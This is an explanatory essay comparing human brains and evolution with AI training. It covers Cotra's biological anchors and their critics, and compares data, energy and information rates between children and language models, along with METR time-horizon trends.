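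By late 2026 there was a good deal of such evidence, including AI systems that learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than the median person. Those systems also had a starting point that evolution lacked, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Their developers can therefore use the results of human intelligence without repeating the steps that produced it, however unlikely those steps were.

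## Evolution counted as computation and compared with AI training

Rerunning evolution on computers would take an enormous amount of computing power, even if intelligence needed no luck to evolve. To estimate how much, researchers treat the evolution of the human brain as a training run. They add up the FLOP that nervous systems performed during that evolution and compare the total with the training compute of AI models.

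The total depends mostly on where the count begins. Counting from the first nervous systems includes every animal that has had one, while counting from a person's birth includes only what one brain did while growing up and leaves out the evolution of the genes that built it. The two totals differ by a factor of about 10^17.

### Repeating evolution in a year

Shulman and Bostrom left out everything before the first nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. This excludes most organisms, since there are about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. Testing a candidate brain means simulating it as it develops and learns, so they counted neurons instead of animals:

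- 10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons each (as in a fruit fly) = 10^24 neurons
- ten times as many, to allow for all other animals = 10^25 neurons

People hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10^18 neurons altogether.

Simulating a neuron can take anything from about 1 FLOP/s, in a model that lumps many neurons together, to 10^10 FLOP/s in a very detailed one. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than real time:

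10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

Shulman and Bostrom put the result at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Their inputs support the upper figure, but at 1 FLOP/s per neuron the lower one should be 10^34. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would have added 15 orders of magnitude, just enough to reach the bottom of their range, 10^31. Colossus, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2025, was more than ten orders of magnitude below that.

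### Cotra's evolution and lifetime anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used to guess how much computation human-level AI needs. The best-known set comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six hypotheses and assumed that developers would use 2020 algorithms.

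Her evolution anchor is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons:

- 10^21 animals alive at any time × 10^4 FLOP/s each = 10^25 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds (roughly 600 million years) = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal here is a nematode, a tiny worm. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra points out that 7 billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were far fewer people, or none, for almost all of the period she counts. Her 10^25 is a speed in FLOP/s, and it matches Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons only by coincidence. Their hypothetical computers would perform 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in a year, so her total falls towards the low end of their range.

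The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing up, using Carlsmith's central estimate of its speed:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra expected that more than 10^24 FLOP would be needed. Babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language, which a model would have to learn. She also cites a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She therefore set the median for this hypothesis at 10^27. But the largest training run of 2019 had used 10^23 FLOP, and if a little more were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already, so she raised the median to 10^28.

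### The genome and neural-network anchors

The other four hypotheses start from the brain's speed and work out how much training a similar network would need:

training FLOP = F × H × number of examples

- F is the computation the model performs in the time it takes to process one second's worth of human experience. Cotra used 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it.
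- The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Ten times as many parameters need about six times as many examples.

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain. She was most uncertain about H, which depends on how long it takes to tell whether an output was good. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but it may take years to tell whether a manager's decision was good. She used three ranges for H, centred on 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. At 32 seconds, each example takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, so her median of 10^31 FLOP would be enough for about 3 × 10^13 examples.

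The genome anchor has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. It is based on the idea that natural selection acted on a compact set of genes, which then built a large brain. Each training example lasts about five years on average, because selection gives feedback only once a generation. Cotra was sceptical because the same reasoning implied that a model able to learn new video games should need only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That much compute cost a few million dollars in 2020, but no such model existed. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, but training it took thousands of times as much compute as that estimate.

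| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The weights are personal judgements. Cotra combined them with forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford the training. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

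### The largest training runs of 2026

OpenAI's first GPT model took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train in 2018, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any known model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. The table shows how long one brain, or all the animals in Cotra's evolution anchor, would take to perform the same amount of computation as these and other training runs.

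| Model | Year | Training FLOP | One brain | All animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 hours | 2 microseconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 years | 0.03 seconds |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 80 years | 0.25 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | over 10^25 | over 300 years | over 1 second |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years | 50 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 30,000 years | 94 seconds |

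The largest known training run used about 940 times as much computation as Cotra's lifetime figure, but only as much as a minute and a half of evolution. Her total for evolution is about 10^14 times larger than the computation used in that run.

Most of these numbers are outside estimates. Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from the chips a company used or from the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no figure.

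Some leading models used much less training compute than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic disclosed in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

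### What passing the lifetime figure shows

Uncertainty about the brain's speed hardly affects the conclusion that AI training has passed the lifetime figure. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 10^26 FLOP in 32 years, and the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra is nine times that. The brain would have to run at nearly 10^18 FLOP/s to match it.

At its peak speed, Colossus could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half, so hardware would no longer be the obstacle if someone found a way for machines to learn as efficiently as children do.

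A model trained with as much computation as the lifetime figure has not necessarily learned what a person learns. GPT-4's training used at least ten times that much, yet the model scored only 27 out of 100 on the ability tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, including zero for storing new memories. The lifetime figure also leaves out the evolution of the genes that let a child learn efficiently.

Some critics think Cotra gave the lifetime anchor too little weight. One of her reasons for giving it low weight was that it doesn't fit how current neural networks scale. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* argues that this reason wouldn't apply to an AI with learning algorithms like the brain's. That is a fair point about what may be possible, but it gives no reason to expect the models companies train now to learn as efficiently as the brain.

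### Is 10^41 too low or too high?

Sempere (2022) points out in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that the evolution anchor leaves out the environment. A program that reran evolution would have to simulate each worm's soil, food and predators as well as its neurons. If the surroundings took as much computation as the neurons, the total would only double. If they took 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, enough for fairly detailed graphics, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that simulating every molecule would be hopeless, but they doubt that evolving intelligence requires a faithful copy of nature. AI programs already learn in simple games and abstract puzzles.

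The objection matters most to people who use 10^41 as a safe upper limit. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the true limit may be far higher.

The energy Earth received from the Sun provides a separate check. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, converts that energy into FLOP and gets upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole human body. These bounds are 4 to 6 orders of magnitude lower than the result of an earlier calculation, which assumed the theoretical maximum efficiency, Landauer's limit.

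Cotra's figure is only 2 to 5 times as large as these bounds, a tiny difference on this scale. The bounds also depend heavily on how much sunlight counts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, all the sunlight intercepted over 10^16 seconds would power nearly 10^47 FLOP. A bound near 10^41 is therefore correct only if about a millionth of the energy was available for computation.

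Engineers would probably need much less than 10^41 FLOP, because natural selection wasn't aimed at intelligence and much of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Cotra adds that animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, which may be far more than a search for intelligence needs, and that survival often depended on luck. Engineers could use smaller populations and tests that depend less on luck. She also points out that AlphaStar, the program trained in the 10^23 FLOP run of 2019, learned to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* with less computation than she counts for one second of evolution. If AI training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

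Nobody knows how large the saving would be. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 5 orders of magnitude off Cotra's figure leaves 10^36 FLOP, which is still far out of reach. Taking off 25 leaves 10^16, which one Colossus chip could do in about ten seconds. With a range this wide, the evolution anchor is little help in predicting when AI will arrive. Cotra left her median at 10^41, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the cells that came before true neurons.

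### Yudkowsky's rejection of biological analogies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, thinks no correction can fix this kind of estimate. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why. Cars don't move by contracting leg muscles, and aeroplanes don't fly by flapping their wings. Telescopes form images much as eyes do, but differ so much in scale that the comparison tells an engineer little. Similarly, the number of worms that lived before humans evolved has no obvious connection with researchers' search for a better algorithm.

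The disagreement is partly about whether the resources nature uses are related at all to those engineers need. The comparison of technologies that Cotra cites suggests a loose relationship, but an error of a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict a year. When pressed, Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own biological range, somewhere between the computation of a human childhood and that of all of evolution. By Cotra's figures, that is 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, which includes nearly all her hypotheses.

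Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argues in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is meant to set limits on when transformative AI is likely. This is a better use of such rough numbers than pinpointing a date, though the upper limit still depends on whether 10^41 is high enough.

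### Why the forecast came out too late

Cotra moved her median from the 2050s to 2040 in 2022, and by 2026 the original date seemed much too late to most forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to her forecast of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but a 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year.

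The difference came mostly from algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate was 3 times. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model has done yet. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

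Small errors in a growth rate compound quickly. A 10^12-fold increase in effective compute would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the median year moved from 2043 to 2030.

Faster progress in algorithms also changes how current models compare with her anchors, because her figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is well above her median for the lifetime hypothesis and below the 10^31 for short horizons. No model has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is some evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, though the effects of a new technology can take years to appear.

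### The dispute over the retrospective

Alexander defends the model as basically sound and says one bad input spoiled it. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly have changed the predicted date.

Critics reply that this cancellation was luck. Rough estimates can work well when each input is approximately right, because independent errors partly cancel. Five inputs that are each wrong by a factor of 2 typically give a result that is wrong by a factor of about 5. But cancellation doesn't help if an input is irrelevant to the question, as they think nematodes are. They see the evolution anchor as a sign that people were using the method to produce numbers without understanding what they measured, and they think it should also have reduced confidence in the other anchors.

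This is a strong objection to giving the evolution anchor any weight, but it doesn't explain the late date. Removing that anchor barely moves the median, while correcting the growth rate moves it by more than a decade.

The critics' other argument is about reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computation after training. Yudkowsky had predicted that some new approach would upset forecasts based on steady growth, and the critics think reasoning models were one. By their estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each increased it about a hundredfold. Alexander thinks the change is too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Others add that using extra computation to answer questions soon becomes expensive, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

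Anthropic's disclosure partly supports the critics. Training most of the company's 2026 models took at most about ten times as much computation as training GPT-4, which set the record in 2023, so larger training runs can explain only part of their improvement. But a defender of Cotra's model can attribute the rest to algorithmic progress, which her model included but underestimated.

The critics also say that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, and that Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date has held up better than Cotra's forecast. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet measure how accurate either forecast was. The retrospective compares Cotra's date with what forecasters now expect.

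## People and AI systems compared on data, energy and speed

The largest known AI training run used about 940 times as much computation as Cotra's figure for one human brain growing up. The gap in words is much wider. A child hears roughly 50 million words by the age of five, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, which would make about 130 million by thirteen at the same pace. BabyLM, a yearly contest for language models trained on small amounts of text, uses an older model called Chinchilla for comparison. Its training set had 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for each word a 13-year-old has heard. (Strictly, these were tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.)

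Training sets have grown since then. Most leading developers don't disclose the size of theirs, but Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3, released in 2025. At one to two tokens per word, that is 140,000 to 280,000 words for every word the child has heard.

Counting bytes instead of words reverses the result. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the optic nerve from one eye can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. For a child who is awake 14 hours a day until the age of thirteen:

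2.4 × 10^8 seconds × 10^8 bits per second = 2.4 × 10^16 bits, or 3,000 terabytes

Qwen3's training text comes to roughly 140 terabytes at about four bytes per token, so one eye could deliver about 20 times as much data.

Most of that visual data is repetitive, though, so an animal may learn little from it. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw edges with orientations spanning only about 40 of the possible 180 degrees. The experience rewired part of their visual cortex, but the change in what they saw amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Words are the fairer unit for comparing how grammar is learned, since blind children also learn to talk, while hours of video are fairer for learning how objects look and move.

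### Models trained on a child's share of words

BabyLM entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

| | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| Best model, 10 million words | 81 |
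| Best model, 100 million words | 86 |
| Individual people | about 90 |
| People's combined judgement | 96 |

Both model scores belong to GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. No entry in the 2026 contest had beaten them by 6 May, when the best English score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Stricter rules may explain part of the drop. In 2024 a model could go over its training text any number of times, but the limit is now ten.

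Even ten passes over 100 million words add up to a billion words of reading, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers argue that people can learn again from what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offer no evidence for this. GPT-BERT's training text also differed from a child's experience. Only about 10% of it was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text generated by a much larger language model. GPT-BERT may therefore have benefited indirectly from the larger model's training data.

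The models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first "is" would give "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on about as many words as a child hears scored barely above chance on forming questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help.

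Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without inborn constraints specific to language. Some researchers think language models refute this argument, because the models have no such constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the models reach human level only with far more text than any child hears. That doesn't prove Chomsky right, since a better general learning method might succeed with as little language as a child hears.

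BLiMP also doesn't measure most of what models learn from the other trillions of words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries in the 2025 contest did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But on a test of basic knowledge about the world, the entries scored close to chance. They were also too weak to be tested with instructions in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that a model must train on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens before it forms the circuits it needs to learn from examples in a prompt.

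Making training more like childhood hasn't helped yet. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no model trained with feedback from a teacher model beat the text-only entries, and no entry trained with pictures beat the organisers' baselines.

### Learning from a child's point of view

Text leaves out what a child sees while someone is talking. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from cameras that young children wore on their heads, with transcripts of the speech. The models scored 54% and 51% on matching words and sentences with pictures, where guessing gives 50%. The same kinds of model scored 67% and 62% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs.

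A caption describes its photograph, while a parent may be talking about lunch as the child looks at a shoe. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by deliberately mismatching some of the captions. One kind of model still scored 61% with three quarters of the captions mismatched, so it learned less from the children's video than from captions that were mostly wrong.

Children cope with such input, and Lin and colleagues suggest that children use clues the models did not use, such as where a speaker is looking or what happened a moment ago. Following a gaze is one of the skills in which two-year-olds do better than chimpanzees. Children can also pick up the shoe and see who reacts, which a model cannot do with a recording.

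Some results are better. An earlier model trained on 61 hours of video from one child's point of view learned to connect some words with objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to three children, using automatic transcription.

Vision without language has gone much better. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 868 hours of similar video, about three months of a child's waking life. The model sees one full frame and a tenth of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it has to separate what things look like from how they move. The researchers could then use it to answer questions about objects without further training. For example, when they shifted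 a small patch of a cup, the model predicted which other parts of the picture would move with it, and those parts made up the cup.

The model judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and came close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. It did about as well on most tasks after training on 132 hours from a single child. The tests covered only very short events, and none checked whether the model expects a hidden object to still exist. Still, the results are good evidence that a learner can get basic visual skills from as much data as a child gets, without inborn knowledge of objects. The researchers did build in the way the model learns, which they distinguish from inborn content such as knowledge of objects.

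### Did evolution already train the child?

A common reply to these comparisons is that evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair count of the child's data would include its ancestors' experience. On this view, evolution corresponds to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, and childhood corresponds only to fine-tuning.

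The size of the genome limits how far this reply can go. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument in 2019. To say which of 10^11 neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits:

- Wiring list for the brain: 37 bits × 10^14 synapses = 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 460 terabytes
- Human genome: 2 bits × 3 × 10^9 letters = 6 × 10^9 bits, about 0.75 gigabytes

A list of every connection in the human brain would be 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if every gene were used only to wire the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, genes can pass on rules for growing and adjusting connections, but not a detailed record of what earlier brains learned.

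Short genetic rules can still specify a lot of wiring. A circuit that detects edges is useful everywhere in the visual field, so the genome needs to describe it only once and the embryo can repeat it. Spiders hunt without being taught, and foals walk within hours of birth. Zador concludes that animals owe most of their behaviour to inherited wiring rather than clever learning, and that training a neural network therefore does the work of both evolution and learning. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea by compressing the connections of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, much as the genome compresses the brain's wiring. Before any further training, the rebuilt networks could perform some tasks almost as well as fully trained ones.

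The reply is half right, because evolution probably gave children a strong head start in seeing, moving, paying attention to people and perhaps in grammar. It can't have given them English, which is too recent and which a baby adopted from anywhere can learn. The head start over chimpanzees also takes up little of the genome, since all the single-letter differences between the two species would fit in a few tens of megabytes. Adding the ancestors' experience to the child's word count would therefore be a mistake, because children inherit almost none of it. They inherit a better way of learning, which is what the data comparison is meant to detect.

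In 2025, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models are a poor route to intelligence because they imitate what people would say. A squirrel, he said, learns from what happens when it acts, and has goals that make some outcomes better than others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that no animal learns everything that way. A newborn zebra runs with the herd too soon to have learned how by trying random muscle movements. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text to give them a working starting point. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" and described the resulting systems as ghosts of human writing rather than animals.

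Sutton and Karpathy agree that language models don't resemble animals, but disagree about whether they should. Zador's argument supports Karpathy's point about the zebra, but it also exposes a weakness in the comparison between pretraining and evolution. After pretraining, a model with a trillion parameters can hold about a terabyte, more than 1,000 times what a genome holds, and much of it is detailed knowledge that genes can't transmit. Pretraining therefore seems closer to inheriting a collection of written knowledge than to inheriting a body plan. Sutton's objection has weakened somewhat since developers began training models on the models' own successful attempts at mathematics and programming, though those models still start from human text.

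### Energy per word

The brain's 20 watts look tiny beside the hundreds of watts that one AI chip uses. But the chip also produces more words per second, so Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares the energy for each word. People talk at about 200 words per minute:

20 joules per second / 3.3 words per second = 6 joules per word

Twelve language models running on recent NVIDIA chips used less than that. While a person talks, their brain also handles sight and hearing and keeps the body alive, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all of its energy because the brain can't switch those functions off.

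The human figure depends heavily on what counts as producing a word:

| Activity | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Talking, brain only | 6 |
| Talking, whole body at 100 watts | 30 |
| Writing 1,000 finished words in an eight-hour day, brain only | 576 |

The same problem affects AI models. If a model generates 20 words of hidden reasoning for each word of its answer, the energy per word of the answer is 21 times the energy per word generated. Energy per finished task would be a fairer measure than energy per word, as long as the person and the model do the task equally well.

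The models' low figure also depends on serving many users at once, known as batching. A chip keeps most of a model in separate memory and has to bring the parameters in to use them. With 10 billion parameters of one byte each, an H100 chip needs about 3 milliseconds to read them all, and it has to do so for every token. If 100 people are waiting for an answer, one reading can serve them all. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, where b is the number of requests in the batch:

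energy per token = m + k/b

Here k is the fixed energy needed to fetch the parameters, and m is the extra energy each request uses. If k were 50 joules and m were 1, serving one user would take 51 joules per token, while serving 50 users together would take 2 joules per token for each. Larger batches also make everyone wait longer. A brain handles one conversation efficiently and has no such trade-off, so it would compare much better with a robot running a model only for itself than with a model shared by many users.

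The brain is also more energy-efficient than AI hardware when the comparison counts operations instead of words. It has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and its neurons fire an average of 0.7 times per second, so at 20 watts it handles 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey fell short of even the lower figure. Colossus managed about 0.7 trillion operations per second per watt in 2025, which is 5 to 50 times less than the brain. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year, a rate that would close the gap in roughly 5 to 13 years. However, a synaptic event and a multiplication aren't the same amount of work, so this comparison is less exact than the one for words.

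### The cost of learning and the size of memory

Energy per word does not include the energy used in training. A person who uses 100 watts for 25 years consumes about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp finds is similar to the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, a small one today. Colossus, at 300 megawatts, would use as much in under five minutes. A 90-day run at that power would consume 650,000 megawatt-hours, as much as about 30,000 people use by the age of 25.

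But developers train a model once, while every person needs an upbringing. Divided among 100 million users, the energy for that 90-day run comes to 6.5 kilowatt-hours each. Raising a person therefore takes less energy than training the model, but more than one user's share of that training. Energy per trained system is the better measure of how efficiently something learns, while energy per user is the better measure of how much a society uses.

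The brain also seems to have far more memory than a chip. Measurements of synapses in rats suggest that a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths, which can store log₂(26), or 4.7 bits. A brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses could therefore store 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest chip in Olin-Ammentorp's survey held 288 gigabytes, so matching a brain would take 200 to 2,000 of them. Since the brain stores this information in the same synapses that process signals, it doesn't have to fetch parameters as a chip does.

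These figures are capacities, and nobody knows how much of the space holds anything useful. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a century and forgot nothing would store only about 4 gigabytes. Much of the brain's capacity may go to skills such as balance or to copies that guard against damage, or it may serve no purpose.

### Ten bits per second

The rate of 10 bits per second comes from Zheng and Meister, who wanted to know how much information human behaviour carries. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit:

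2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

People process information at a similar rate in tasks that don't depend on finger movements. In blindfold contests, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements and a record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which works out to 12 bits per second. The rate is 18 bits per second for memorising a shuffled deck of cards and 5 for memorising binary digits. Playing the video game *StarCraft* gives 10.

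The method counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder doesn't, because the text stays the same. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that including the unconscious signals people use to walk or catch themselves when they trip would give a vastly higher rate.

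The figure is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister list rates from 5 to about 50 bits per second, including 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. People don't talk three times as fast as they listen, so much of that difference must come from how researchers estimated the predictability of speech.

The rate also doesn't measure how much thinking someone does. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person's behaviour, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister can't fully explain why the output is so low, or why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. In Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, they suggest that the first brains evolved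 to steer animals towards food and away from predators, and that an animal can follow only one path at a time. Human ancestors also lived in surroundings that changed slowly enough for this rate to be sufficient.

### Machine output and copying

A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 50 words per second, or 250 bits by the typist's measure. One copy therefore works at 25 times the human rate, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. This comparison is fair for jobs where the amount of text matters, such as translating an archive of documents. It is as uninformative for a hard problem as it is for the chess player, because most of the text might be failed attempts.

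Machines have a larger advantage in copying, and it doesn't depend on the choice of unit. A typical American home can download about 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times. At that speed, it would take about eight and a half hours to download a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, including everything it had learned in training. A typist working at 10 bits per second would need 25,000 years to enter the same file.

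People can learn faster from a short explanation, which builds on the language that teacher and pupil often share and on the biology they mostly have in common. But no one can pass on a whole skill this way, and a trainee surgeon still needs years of practice. Copying an AI model also copies its mistakes, so asking 1,000 copies for an opinion is much less informative than asking 1,000 people who learned separately.

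## The measured pace of biological evolution and of AI progress

Hominin brains tripled in volume in about 3 million years. The algorithms that train AI models have recently tripled in efficiency about once a year, going by the rate in John Crox's review of Cotra's forecast. If growth is steady, its doubling time is:

doubling time = period × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

This gives about 1.9 million years for brain volume and 7.6 months for algorithms.

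Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives current growth rates for chips and training compute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers models up to late 2025. Faisal (2026) reports the latest doubling time for time horizons, from METR's November 2026 update, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

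| Quantity | Doubling time | Speed relative to brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Hominin brain volume | 1.9 million years | 1 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 1.1 million |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 7.6 months | 3 million |
| Time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.5 million |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.4 million |
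| Time horizon, 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 5.3 million |
| Time horizon, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 6.3 million |

These are different quantities, so the last column doesn't mean that AI is becoming intelligent millions of times faster than our ancestors did. Brain volume and training compute are inputs, and doubling an input need not double ability. Human brains have even shrunk since the Upper Palaeolithic, while technology advanced faster than ever. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how much better a system is when its score doubles.

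The gap is too large for the difference in units to explain. Even if one doubling of brain volume were worth 1,000 doublings of the time horizon, AI would still be improving about 6,000 times as fast as brain volume grew. The millions of years that evolution took are therefore no guide to how long engineers will need.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

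chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the system has a 50% chance of success. If b were 1, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon.

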